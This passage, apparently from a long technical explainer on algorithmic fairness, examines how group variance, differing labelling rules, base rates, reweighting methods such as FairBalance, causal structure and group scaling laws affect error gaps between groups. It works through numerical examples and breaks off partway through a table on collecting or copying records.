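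The same reasoning works with many features. Fallah and colleagues express each group's excess error, the expected increase in squared error due to limited data, as:

excess error of group g = Tr(Σ_g M)

The matrix Σ_g describes how group g's features vary, separately and together. M contains the average squares and products of the errors in the learned weights. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Changing the group shares can change M, but M is always the same for both groups. So if Σ_B = 4Σ_A, then Tr(Σ_B M) = 4 Tr(Σ_A M), and B's excess error is four times A's at any group shares.

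The next table applies this to 3,000 records with ten independent features, each with a variance of 1 in A and 4 in B. The noise variance is 1 in both groups. With weights fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error on the training records, A's excess error is approximately 10 / (number from A + 4 × number from B).

| Records from A | Records from B | Excess error for A | Excess error for B |
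|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 300 | 0.0026 | 0.0103 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.0013 | 0.0053 |
| 300 | 2,700 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |

Raising B's share from 10% to 50% cuts the excess error by almost half for both groups, because the weights can be estimated more precisely from records with more varied features. But the ratio between the two groups' excess errors does not change.

The total errors differ by much less than this ratio because they also include the noise. At equal shares, they are about 1.001 for A and 1.005 for B. Unequal exposure to estimation error matters most when the dataset is small for the number of features. Fallah and colleagues simulated such a case, with 15 features and 30 records from each group. One group had 2.5 times the spread of the other, and limited data increased the more varied group's error by more on average. When they gave the groups equal spreads but unequal numbers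 of records (50 and 30), both groups' errors rose by roughly the same amount.

The exact ratio holds only if both groups have the same true weights, or if the developer already knows how the features vary and uses the estimator that Fallah and colleagues derive. Otherwise, the formula has an extra term that can raise one group's error while lowering the other's.

#### The fairness-accuracy frontier

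Fallah and colleagues use these results to study how limited data affect the fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model does at least as well on the error for A, the error for B and the gap between them, and better on at least one of the three. In the cases they focus on, moving along the frontier means giving more weight to one group's error and less to the other's.

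A developer can choose a point on the frontier, but a model trained on limited data will usually miss it. Suppose the groups have different true weights and the trained model ends up slightly too close to the best rule for A. A's error then falls and B's rises. These changes largely cancel in the developer's weighted total, so the total can rise only slightly even when a larger amount of error shifts from A to B.

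Fallah and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of records between the groups to keep the weighted total loss low. If the developer knows how the features vary, gives both groups equal weight and faces equal noise in each, a group with twice the spread should supply roughly twice as many records. This reduces the total loss but does not remove the fourfold ratio.

Equal numbers can be a better choice if the developer must also learn how the features vary. Mistakes about this variation can lead to the wrong compromise between the groups' rules, and the resulting loss grows as the rules become more different. If the features behave similarly in other respects, equal numbers minimise the upper bound on this part of the loss. In simulations, the best split moved towards 50–50 as the difference between the rules increased.

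### How the advantage can change during training

The calculations so far describe fully trained models. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) use the same two clouds in *Bias in Motion* to study how a classifier's errors change while it learns. The classifier learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly for each new example to reduce the squared error on it. They prove that, with many features, the training path approaches the solution of a set of differential equations, which they solve exactly.

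If both groups' data are centred at the origin and their labelling rules differ slightly, error initially falls faster for the more varied group, by a factor close to the ratio of the groups' spreads. This happens because the more varied group's examples have larger feature values and so cause larger changes in the weights.

The groups' shares become important later. With small enough adjustments, the classifier eventually aligns more closely with the rule of whichever group has the larger value of:

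group share × feature spread

At equal shares, this is the more varied group, the opposite of what Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found. The two studies consider different problems. When the groups share a rule and data are scarce, a slightly wrong rule would misclassify few members of a tight cluster away from the boundary. When the groups' rules conflict, no linear classifier can match both, and examples with larger feature values have more influence on the compromise.

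A large enough share of the examples can outweigh a smaller spread. If B has four times the spread of A but only 20% of the examples, share times spread is the same for both groups. If B's share is below 20%, training can favour B at first and A at the end, so which group has the higher error depends on when the developer stops training.

Separating the groups' centres can add an earlier phase to training. In one example, a group with a variance of 0.1 supplied 75% of the data, and a group with a variance of 0.5 supplied the rest. The classifier first favoured the larger, tighter group because that group's location helped predict its members' labels. It then favoured the more varied group before returning to the larger one. Share times standard deviation was about 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the more varied one, which matches the final result. With equal shares, the products would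 have been 0.16 and 0.35, so the formula would have predicted that the classifier would end up favouring the more varied group.

Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in small neural networks trained on images. In one test, the networks had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. The researchers rescaled the pixel values so that one group, which made up 10% of the images, had five times the spread of the other. Its error was lower than the other group's early in training and higher at the end.

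Another test used photographs of animals and objects from the CIFAR10 dataset, with groups that differed in average brightness instead of spread. The darker group needed a larger share of the training data to reach the same loss as the brighter one. Changing the shares had almost no effect until late in training.

However, brightness and pixel scale are imperfect substitutes for variety. A group of bright photographs may be very similar, and rescaling each group's images could remove the difference without making either group more diverse. The tests support the claim that diverse groups have an advantage less well than the claim that features with larger values have more influence on training.

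### Model size and features that vary in only one group

Subramonian and colleagues examine how model size affects the gap in error between groups. They divide the gap under one shared model by the gap under two separate models, one for each group. A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap, which they call bias amplification. The gap can be large even when the ratio is 1, because the separate models may have the same gap.

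The experiments used groups of equal size with different feature variances and different labelling rules. In one set, with three features for every four examples, models with more parameters than examples generally widened the gap, while smaller models generally narrowed it. A strong penalty on large weights, or a short training time, brought the ratio close to 1. In other experiments, very large models widened the gap most when the number of features was close to the number of examples. The same balanced dataset can therefore lead to different gaps depending on the model's size and training.

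They also tested a neural network on coloured digits, with red and green as the two equally common groups. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had a large gap in error between red and green digits. A single network trained on both had a much smaller gap, because the cleaner red labels also helped it classify green digits.

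Subramonian and colleagues also consider features that vary only in the minority group. Suppose nobody in A has a foreign qualification, while applicants in B have many different ones. The classifier must then learn how to weight these qualifications from B's records alone. In their theory, larger variance in such features can increase the minority's error, especially at certain model sizes. A larger model does not always remove the gap in error, even if both groups have the same labelling rule.

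In the fourfold example, by contrast, every feature varied in both groups, and records from either group improved all the weights. Two groups can have similar overall spread and still differ in how much data from each improves predictions about the other.

### Are women more varied in drug trials?

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues illustrate their model with drug testing. Researchers have historically included too few women, partly because they assumed that hormonal changes made women's data more variable. If women are both under-represented and more varied, the model suggests that equal numbers may not be enough and that trials should include more women than men.

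The assumption about variability has little support in animal research. *Sexual dimorphism in trait variability and its eco-evolutionary and statistical implications* (Zajitschek, Zajitschek and colleagues, 2020) compared 218 traits in 26,916 mice. Across all traits, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was about 0.5% higher in males (95% confidence interval from 0.9% lower to 1.8% higher). Males varied about 8% more in body-form traits, such as size, while females varied about 7% more in immune traits.

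Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. *Female rats are not more variable than male rats* (Becker, Prendergast and Liang, 2016) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of 311 neuroscience articles. *Sex differences in variability across timescales in BALB/c mice* describes an analysis of 293 articles on mice, which found that females were not significantly more variable on any type of measurement and that males were substantially more variable on several traits.

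Variability also depends on how researchers keep the animals. *Are females more variable than males in gene expression?* explains that male mice living together form dominance hierarchies, which lead to different testosterone levels. *Analysis of the sex-specific variability of blood parameters* reports that the review of 293 articles found that group housing increased variability by 37% in both sexes. This is much larger than the average sex differences that Zajitschek and colleagues found.

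The mathematical models use the variance rather than the coefficient of variation. For immune traits, female mice had both higher averages and higher coefficients of variation, which together imply a variance roughly 28% higher in females. In the regression example, a difference of that size in every feature would give females 28% more excess error, compared with 300% more for a group with four times the variance. For body-form traits, males would have about a third more excess error than females.

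The mice lived in controlled laboratories, and Zajitschek and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to groups of people. The mice were also untreated, so the study did not test whether responses to a drug vary more in one sex. Researchers would have to measure variability in the relevant human data to decide whether a trial needs more women than men for this reason.

Including women matters even if they are no more varied than men. *Sex differences in variability across timescales in BALB/c mice* cites research on cancer treatments given at particular times of day. A schedule developed in studies of men increased men's survival but reduced women's. A difference in spread alone would not explain this reversal, which suggests that the two groups respond differently to the same treatment.

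## What if the groups follow different rules or have different outcome rates?

If two groups follow different labelling rules, the same features point to different outcomes, and a single classifier can't fit both groups perfectly. Training on equal numbers from each group can change how well the classifier fits each one, but the rules still conflict. If the groups have different base rates, any imperfect predictions must also treat them unequally in at least one respect.

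### One classifier for two rules

Suppose some of the employer's applicants have the same qualifications and the same gap in their work history. Among these applicants, 80% of those in group A complete the course, perhaps because they usually spent the gap studying, compared with only 30% of those in group B. A classifier that isn't given group membership must make the same prediction for all of them.

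| | Error for A | Error for B | Average at equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict completion for everyone | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Predict dropout for everyone | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Best prediction for each group | 20% | 30% | 25% |

No mix of A and B in the training data gives both groups their best prediction for this profile. With equal numbers, training favours predicting completion, which is best for A but causes extra errors for B. The prediction reverses only if B supplies more than 60% of the people with this profile, and A then has the extra errors.

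In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measure the harm from this compromise by comparing the best group-blind classifier, which does not use group membership, with the best pair of split classifiers, one for each group. The benefit of splitting is the reduction in the worse-off group's loss. One version of their loss is the average distance between a person's score and the true probability. If everyone had the profile above, the best shared score would be 55%, which is 25 percentage points from each group's true probability. Split classifiers could give the correct probabilities, so the benefit would be 25 points.

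With unlimited data, splitting never makes either group worse off on such measures. The benefit is largest when the rules differ but the groups have similar features. If their features hardly overlap, a flexible classifier can apply a different rule to each group even without group membership as an input. Where they do overlap, neither more records nor a more flexible model can remove the conflict between the rules.

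### Test scores, grades and scarce places

*Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. Test scores predict success for a privileged group, A, and grades predict it for an unprivileged group, B. The groups are equally large and have equal base rates and correct labels, but test scores predict success in A better than grades predict it in B.

An experiment tested this on 10,000 artificial applicants. In group A, qualified applicants averaged 13 on the test and unqualified ones averaged 3. In group B, both averaged 8, so test scores didn't help distinguish them, but qualified applicants' grades averaged 10 and unqualified applicants' grades averaged 0. The standard deviation was 2 for test scores and 5 for grades, so qualified and unqualified applicants overlapped more in B than in A.

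The classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class and gives more weight to a feature that separates the classes clearly in the combined data. Under the paper's formula, a point on the test counts about three times as much as a point in grades. The next table shows the results when half the applicants in each group are qualified. The figures for qualified applicants follow from the selection and false positive rates that Haider and colleagues report.

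| | Places for 10% | No fixed limit | Places for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's selection rate | 17.3% | 49.9% | 82.4% |
| B's selection rate | 2.7% | 49.4% | 97.6% |
| Qualified applicants admitted, A | 35% | 97% | 100% |
| Qualified applicants admitted, B | 5% | 73% | 100% |
| Unqualified applicants admitted, A | 0.0% | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Unqualified applicants admitted, B | 0.3% | 25.9% | 95.5% |

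When places are scarce, a qualified applicant from A is about seven times as likely to get in as one from B. The heavily weighted test carries no information about B, so B's overall scores bunch in the middle and few clear the high cut-off. When places are plentiful, the cut-off is low and nearly everyone in B passes it. B then has the higher selection rate, but the extra admissions go to unqualified people, who may drop out with student debt.

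With no fixed limit, the selection rates are almost equal, which is close to statistical parity, but the classifier's error is still about 3% for A and 26% for B. Separate classifiers would have errors of 0.6% and 15.6%, so sharing one raises the error by about 11 percentage points for B and only about 2.5 for A. The 15-point gap that would remain with separate classifiers comes from B's less informative features.

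Different rules do not always produce a gap in error between groups. When Haider and colleagues gave grades the same standard deviation as test scores, the shared classifier had an error of about 4% for both groups, while a separate classifier for each group would have had an error of about 0.5%.

The example is deliberately extreme, since real test scores are rarely useless for an entire group. With more features, the gaps in accuracy and selection rates were smaller, but a gap in false positive rates remained. The paper also examines COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. Predictions based only on juvenile felony counts were 61% accurate for white defendants and 50% accurate for Black defendants. But when a classifier used all the features, its accuracy for the two groups differed by only 0.5 percentage points, so a single feature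 can be much more predictive for one group without producing a large gap in overall accuracy.

### Would separate classifiers be better?

In the two-cloud model of artificial data, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied how closely the groups' rules agreed. If the rules differed and one group was small, the classifier's accuracy on that group could fall below 80% of its accuracy on the larger one. This could also happen when the groups shared a rule, if a group's position was correlated with its members' labels. Giving the groups equal shares of the training data closed the gap in both cases because the groups were otherwise symmetrical, but when the rules differed, the classifier was still a compromise between them.

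Separate classifiers avoid this compromise, but each has less training data. When the smaller group supplied 10% of the examples, splitting the dataset tended to reduce accuracy for that group further. If the two groups' rules were similar enough, the larger group's examples also helped a shared classifier learn the smaller group's rule. At intermediate dataset sizes, both groups benefited from sharing a classifier.

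The gain disappears if the groups' rules differ too much. It can also disappear in very small datasets, where the shared classifier overfits and the smaller group loses more accuracy. In very large datasets, the larger group no longer gains, because it has enough examples to learn its own rule.

Suppose a shared classifier adds four percentage points to B's error: three from compromising between the groups and one from having only 10,000 training records. A separate classifier for B would avoid the compromise, but training on only B's 1,000 records would add six points. If the employer had ten times as many records and the error from limited data fell tenfold, the shared classifier would add 3.1 points and the separate one only 0.6.

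Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for limited data. The effect of splitting depends on how much the groups' best classifiers disagree, how similar the groups' features are, and how complex the model is relative to the number of records. They illustrate these effects with experiments on 40 datasets.

The law may also prohibit separate classifiers. Treating otherwise similar people differently because of their group is disparate treatment, which can be illegal in hiring. Wang and colleagues argue that such treatment can be legal and ethical in healthcare when it makes predictions more accurate.

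### Balancing labels within each group

Different base rates can create a gap in error rates even when both groups follow the same rule and have plenty of data. Suppose a classifier scores each applicant by the estimated probability that they will complete the course. If the classifier is a standard logistic regression with group membership as a feature, each group's average score on the training data equals its base rate, which is 80% for A and 60% for B.

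Let c₁ be the average score of people who completed the course and c₀ the average score of those who dropped out. If these averages are the same in both groups, they must satisfy two equations:

A: 0.8 × c₁ + 0.2 × c₀ = 0.8

B: 0.6 × c₁ + 0.4 × c₀ = 0.6

The first equation gives c₀ = 4 × (1 − c₁), and the second gives c₀ = 1.5 × (1 − c₁). Both hold only if c₁ is 1 and c₀ is 0, so every prediction is perfect. An imperfect classifier must therefore give different average scores to A and B among completers, dropouts or both. Equal numbers from each group would not change these equations.

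Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, address this problem by reweighting the records. Each record's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of people in that group with the same label. In the employer's original data, this gives:

| Records | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completed | 7,200 | 1.25 | 9,000 |
| A, dropped out | 1,800 | 5 | 9,000 |
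| B, completed | 600 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| B, dropped out | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

Completions and dropouts now count equally within each group, but B still has only 10% of the total weight. Both equations become 0.5 × c₁ + 0.5 × c₀ = 0.5, so the groups can have the same average scores without perfect predictions.

The weights do not guarantee that c₁ and c₀ will be the same in both groups, because the new equation requires only that they add up to 1. Completers and dropouts could average 90% and 10% in A but 60% and 40% in B. Yu and colleagues can guarantee a partial form of equalized odds, called zero average odds difference. The average odds difference is the mean of the gap between the groups in true positive rates (the proportion of completers admitted) and the gap in false positive rates. In the example, these gaps are 30 points and −30 points, so they cancel.

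#### How well it worked

Yu and colleagues tested FairBalance with logistic regression on eight datasets. The table gives the median results on new data for four of them, before and after applying the method. Each gap is the largest between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rates | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85% → 81% | 19 → 8 points | 14 → 3 points |
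| COMPAS | 67% → 66% | 23 → 7 points | 31 → 5 points |
| Bank marketing | 90% → 84% | 13 → 7 points | 9 → 2 points |
| Credit-card default | 81% → 69% | 4 → 17 points | 6 → 13 points |

The first three results are good evidence that balancing labels within groups can make error rates more equal, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. On the credit-card data, the method made both gaps in yes-or-no decisions larger, even though the average odds gap in the scores fell from eight points to one. The theory applies to average scores on the training data, and two groups with similar averages can have different numbers of people above the cut-off.

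A variant of FairBalance gave every combination of group and label the same total weight, so that the groups also counted equally. FairBalance was in the top rank for the average odds gap in scores on all eight datasets, and the variant on six. In these tests, equalising the groups' total weights gave no overall benefit beyond that of balancing labels within each group.

An older method by Kamiran and Calders gives every group the same label proportions without forcing them to be 50–50. On the credit-card data, it reduced the gap in false negative rates from four points to one and kept accuracy at 81%. On the income data, it was less effective than FairBalance, leaving a gap of 17 points.

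#### What the method assumes

The theory assumes that the labels are correct, the groups' data are independent and the average prediction error in training is zero. If past managers marked B's trainees unfairly, equal error rates measured against those marks would not make the predictions fair.

The new weights also change what a score means. If the model uses group membership and fits the weighted data well, a score of 50% corresponds to a true completion chance of 80% in A but 60% in B. With a cut-off of 50%, the employer would reject an applicant from A with a 70% chance of completing the course and accept one from B with the same chance. Some people would consider this acceptable for the sake of more equal error rates, while others would call it unfair.

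*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing labels across the whole dataset can unbalance the groups. Suppose a dataset has 200 people from group A and 200 from group B. All 100 positive cases belong to B, as do 100 of the 300 negative cases. If a developer randomly discards 200 negative cases to equalise the labels, about 133 of the remaining 200 people will belong to B, raising its share from 50% to about 67%.

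### Why balanced labels can still mislead

Schrouff and colleagues study joint balancing, which removes the statistical association between group and label, for instance by giving every group the same base rate. They describe each prediction task with a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Whether balancing works depends on how the group, the label and the features are connected in this graph.

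Joint balancing works well if the group affects only features that have nothing to do with the label. In one experiment, neural networks classified handwritten digits as small or large. The images contained red or blue noise, whose colour was strongly associated with the answer in the original training data. Joint balancing raised accuracy on test images without this association from 72% to 88%, and from 38% to 84% in the worst subgroup.

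#### A feature with two causes

Balancing can fail if the group and the label both affect the same feature. Consider a skin test that reacts if a person has an infection or has received a certain vaccine. Everyone in B has had the vaccine and nobody in A has. The causal graph has two arrows:

infection → test reaction ← group

Suppose the training data contain 100 infected and 100 uninfected people from each group, so the groups have equal shares and equal base rates. The test reacts in all 200 infected people and in the 100 uninfected people from group B. Two-thirds of the people with a reaction are therefore infected, and everyone without a reaction is uninfected.

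The best classifier that uses only the test result gives a score of 2/3 for a reaction and 0 otherwise. Everyone in B gets 2/3, while the average score in A is 1/3. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier labels everyone in A correctly but wrongly labels all 100 uninfected people in B as infected. B's group error is 50%, and more records of the same kind would not reduce it.

Schrouff and colleagues built a similar connection into the digit images. Networks trained on balanced data were 90% accurate on data like their training set but only 67% accurate on images without the misleading connection. Accuracy in the worst subgroup was close to zero.

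#### How balancing can interfere with another remedy

Regularisation adds a penalty during training to discourage unwanted behaviour. To make a classifier fairer, a developer might penalise it when its scores depend on group membership. This penalty can work well on the original data but badly after joint balancing.

Suppose half the trainees in each group have relevant experience. Support at home also helps people finish the course, but it is more common in A and does not appear in the records. The graph is:

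experience → completion ← support at home — group

The plain line means that support and group are associated. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the completions are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with experience | 450 | 450 |
| 500 without experience | 350 | 150 |
| Completion rate | 80% | 60% |

To balance the data, the employer reweights the records so that both groups have a 70% completion rate. This gives more weight to dropouts in A, most of whom lack experience, and to completers in B, most of whom have it. The weighted share of people with experience therefore falls to 47% in A and rises to 56% in B.

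Experience was not associated with group in the original data, but it is in the balanced data. A penalty on scores that depend on group would therefore discourage the classifier from using experience, a legitimate predictor. Without balancing, the classifier could use experience fully and still avoid the penalty.

Schrouff and colleagues found this kind of interference when they predicted whether readers would rate Amazon reviews as helpful. They added artificial word endings that were associated with the rating. Balancing alone made accuracy more stable when this association changed. But adding a moderate penalty to the balanced training made accuracy less stable, and models trained with similar penalties on the original data were more accurate overall.

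Real data can contain several unwanted associations at once. Schrouff and colleagues tried to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where it was much rarer among men than among women. Joint balancing raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 31% to 67% and roughly halved the violation of equalized odds. A substantial gap remained, and their tests suggested that another factor was associated with hair colour. They recommend considering the causal graph before balancing, although developers often don't know it.

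### How much unfairness must remain?

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate how much unfairness remains when groups have different base rates. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated across the whole population, though not necessarily within each group.

They consider two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration within groups means that people with the same score have different chances of a positive outcome depending on their group. Error imbalance means that people with the same outcome have different average scores depending on their group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two are linked:

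miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

The squared error counts a positive outcome as 1 and a negative one as 0. The difference in group prevalence is A's share of people with positive outcomes minus its share of people with negative outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

Each difference on the left has a weight. For error imbalance, the weight is the fraction of people with a given outcome, multiplied by A's share and B's share of those people. For miscalibration, the weight is calculated the same way for people with a given score. A difference counts most when many people have that outcome or score and both groups are well represented among them.

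#### The identity in numbers

Suppose the employer tests a model on 1,000 people from each group, and 800 in A and 600 in B complete the course. A makes up 800/1,400 = 57.1% of completers and 200/600 = 33.3% of dropouts, so the difference in group prevalence is 0.238.

If the model gives everyone a score of 70%, its mean squared error is 0.21 and the budget is 0.21 × 0.238 = 0.05. All the scores are the same, so there is no error imbalance. But the chance of completing the course is 80% in A and 60% in B. Multiplying this difference of 0.2 by its weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives 0.05, so miscalibration accounts for the whole budget.

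The next table compares this model with three others. The employer's original classifier only admits or rejects people, so its two scores are the overall completion rates among those it would admit (91.5%) and those it would reject (17.2%).

| Model | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Error imbalance | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 80% for A, 60% for B | 0.200 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
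| Employer's original classifier | 0.096 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model is calibrated within each group, but A's completers and dropouts both score 20 points higher than B's. The employer's classifier uses more information about each person and has less than half the total unfairness of either simple model. It still has some of both kinds of unfairness, even though the groups are the same size.

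The identity describes the people the model makes predictions about, so the group shares in the training data can affect the budget only by changing the model's accuracy. Balancing those shares might reduce the mean squared error, but it would not change the difference in base rates between groups of future applicants.

#### The impossibility result

If the model is calibrated within groups and has no error imbalance for either outcome, the left-hand side is zero, so the right-hand side must be zero too. That requires either perfect predictions or equal base rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published this impossibility result in 2016. The identity also implies that less accurate predictions leave more total unfairness to distribute.

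Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS and three other datasets. As they gave the models more features, accuracy usually rose and total unfairness fell. Existing fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another. When these methods also reduced accuracy, total unfairness rose.

A budget of zero does not guarantee fairness, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. In the admissions example with no fixed limit, the base rates were equal, so the budget was zero. But the classifier admitted 97% of qualified applicants from A and 73% from B, and 3% of unqualified applicants from A and 26% from B. The first difference favours A and the second favours B, so they nearly cancel in the identity. This cancellation does not help rejected applicants or people admitted to a course they cannot finish.

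The impossibility result does not always apply when a model predicts a number. Suppose exam marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the only feature is whether a person's mark is above 50. The best predictions are 25 for the lower half and 75 for the upper half. Suppose also that group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to marks. Both kinds of unfairness are then zero, because people with the same prediction have the same average mark in each group, and people with the same mark get the same prediction. This holds even though the groups have different average marks and the predictions are imperfect.

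## How many examples does the smaller group need for comparable accuracy?

The number of examples a group needs depends on how fast its error falls as the dataset grows, and on the level at which the error stops falling. Rolf and colleagues express both in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a group's error from the size and group mix of the training set. Under this law, the mix that minimises overall error usually differs from the mix that gives two groups the same error, and neither is necessarily 50/50.

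### The group scaling law

For a group g, the law is:

group error = s_g² × n_g^(−p) + t_g² × n^(−q) + d_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together.

| Term | What it represents | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| s_g² × n_g^(−p) | Error from having too few examples of this group | More examples from the group |
| t_g² × n^(−q) | Error from having too few examples overall | More examples from anyone |
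| d_g | Floor: the noise floor plus any lasting model bias | Better features or a better model |

The numbers s_g² and t_g² set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast they shrink. Halving the first term takes twice as many examples from the group if p is 1, four times as many if p is 0.5, and 32 times as many if p is 0.2.

If the employer trained a separate classifier for each group, records from A could not help B, so t_B would be zero. If the groups did not differ in any way that mattered for prediction, and the model reflected this, s_g would be zero and only the total number of records would matter. Most shared classifiers fall between these two cases.

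Rolf and colleagues derive the law for one such case, a linear regression with the same weights for everyone but a different starting level for each group. With k features, the expected squared error for group g is approximately:

noise variance × (1 + 1/n_g + k/n)

With 20 features and the employer's original 10,000 records, the last two terms are 0.001 and 0.002 for B, and 0.0001 and 0.002 for A. B has a ninth as many records as A, but its error is only about 0.001 higher, because the model has to learn only one number from B's records alone. A small group needs many examples of its own only if there is a lot about it that the model cannot learn from the other group's examples.

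#### Realistic exponents

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) analysed 1,648 learning curves that 127 graduate students produced from 18 datasets. The median exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as examples are added, was about 0.5. For linear and logistic regression it was 0.83, so halving the part of the error that data can remove would take about 2.3 times as many examples. For random forests it was 0.33, so the same reduction would take about eight times as many.

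Error can fall much more slowly on large datasets. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports exponents of 0.34 for data from the trading firm Jane Street, 0.18 for weather and 0.0055 for delivery times. With an exponent of 0.0055, ten times as much data would remove only about 1% of the removable error. Both studies fitted curves to whole datasets, not to individual groups, so their exponents are only a rough guide to p.

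### The share that minimises overall error

Overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by population share. If the size of the dataset is fixed, changing the mix affects only the first term of each group's error. Writing π for population share, the part of the overall error that depends on the mix is:

π_A × s_A² × n_A^(−p) + π_B × s_B² × n_B^(−p)

One more record from group g lowers this by approximately p × π_g × s_g² × n_g^(−p−1). At the best mix, an extra record must be equally valuable whichever group it comes from. Otherwise, the employer could lower the overall error by exchanging a record from one group for a record from the other. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives:

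n_B / n_A = (π_B s_B² / π_A s_A²)^(1/(p+1))

Each group's best share is therefore proportional to (population share × s²)^(1/(p+1)).

Suppose B makes up 10% of future applicants and p is 1. If s² is the same for both groups, the ratio is √(1/9) = 1/3, so B should supply 25% of the records. If s² is four times as large for B, the ratio is √(4/9) = 2/3, so B should supply 40%. Equal shares minimise the overall error only if s² is nine times as large for B.

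The best share for B exceeds 10% because each extra record from a group helps less than the one before. Only a tenth of applicants belong to B, but if B also supplies 10% of the records and s² is the same for both groups, another record from B lowers the overall error nine times as much as another from A. At a 25% share, the part of the overall error that depends on the mix is 20% lower than at either 10% or 50%.

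The same logic applies to more than two groups. Rolf and colleagues prove that if s² is equal across groups, any group whose population share is no larger than average should supply at least its population share of the training data. With p = 1 and four groups that make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, the best shares are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%. The two smallest groups should each supply several times their population share, but far less than the 25% each would supply in balanced data.

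These results depend on the assumption that each group learns partly from its own examples. Fallah and colleagues reach a different answer for a linear regression that fits one compromise set of weights to both groups. If the developer knows how the features vary, the recommended ratio is:

n_B / n_A = (weight on B × noise in B × spread term for B) / (weight on A × noise in A × spread term for A)

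The weights are how much importance the developer gives to each group's error, and noise is the standard deviation of the outcomes around their predicted values. If noise and spread are equal and B has a weight of 10%, B should supply 10% of the records instead of 25%. B's own rule counts for only a tenth of the compromise, so mistakes in estimating it add little to the total error. If the developer gives both groups a weight of 50%, they should supply equal numbers of records. Whether to over-sample a minority to improve overall accuracy therefore depends on how the model combines what it learns from each group.

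### The share that gives equal error

A different condition applies if the goal is equal error. Writing out the law for both groups gives:

s_A² × n_A^(−p) + t_A² × n^(−q) + d_A = s_B² × n_B^(−p) + t_B² × n^(−q) + d_B

If the floors match and the shared terms are equal or negligible, they cancel. The condition is then:

n_B / n_A = (s_B² / s_A²)^(1/p)

Population share does not appear in this formula. If s² is also equal, the groups need equal numbers of examples, so balanced data do give equal error in this case. If s² differs, the exponent has a large effect. The table assumes that s² is twice as large for B and that B makes up 10% of the population.

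| p | B's share for the lowest overall error | Records from B per record from A for equal error | B's share for equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 32 | 97% |

As p falls, the two goals require increasingly different splits of the data. Extra records from B remove less error, so there is less reason to give up records from A to get them. But equal error still requires B to overcome its twofold disadvantage, which takes more records when each one helps less.

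To see the effect on each group, suppose the employer can afford 10,000 records in total. Let p and q each be 0.5, and let s² be 1 for A and 2 for B. For both groups, let t² be 1 and the floor be 5%.

| Records from A | Records from B | Error for A | Error for B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| 7,316 | 2,684 | 7.2% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
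| 2,000 | 8,000 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Moving from the original mix to equal shares would reduce B's error by 3.5 percentage points and leave the overall error almost unchanged. Balancing is worthwhile in this example, even though it does not close the gap. Going further, until the two groups have equal error rates, raises A's error by more than it lowers B's. A developer who looked only at overall error would see little reason to prefer any of the first three mixes.

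### Reaching a target, and when no number is enough

Developers may instead want to know how many records would bring a group's error down to a particular level. Ignoring the shared term, the answer is:

n_B = (s_B² / (target error − d_B))^(1/p)

With s_B² = 2, p = 0.5 and a floor of 5%, the requirements are:

| Target error for B | Records needed from B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 7% | 10,000 |
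| 6% | 40,000 |
| 5.1% | 4,000,000 |
| 5% or lower | No number is enough |

The number of records needed rises quickly as the target error rate approaches the 5% floor. Going from 10% to 7% reduces total error by less than a third, but it cuts the removable error above the floor from five points to two, which takes more than six times as many records.

If the target is A's error and B's floor is higher, the difference in the formula is negative and there is no solution. In the earlier example, B's error could not fall below 14% and A's was 9%, so no number of records from B could have closed the gap.

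### Collecting, copying and discarding records

The employer could balance its original records by collecting new ones from B, copying those it has or discarding most of A's. With the same invented values for s², t², p, q and the floor as before, the law gives these errors:

| Training set | Distinct records from A | Distinct records from B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 1,000 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
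| Collect 8,000 from B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6.8% | 7.9% |
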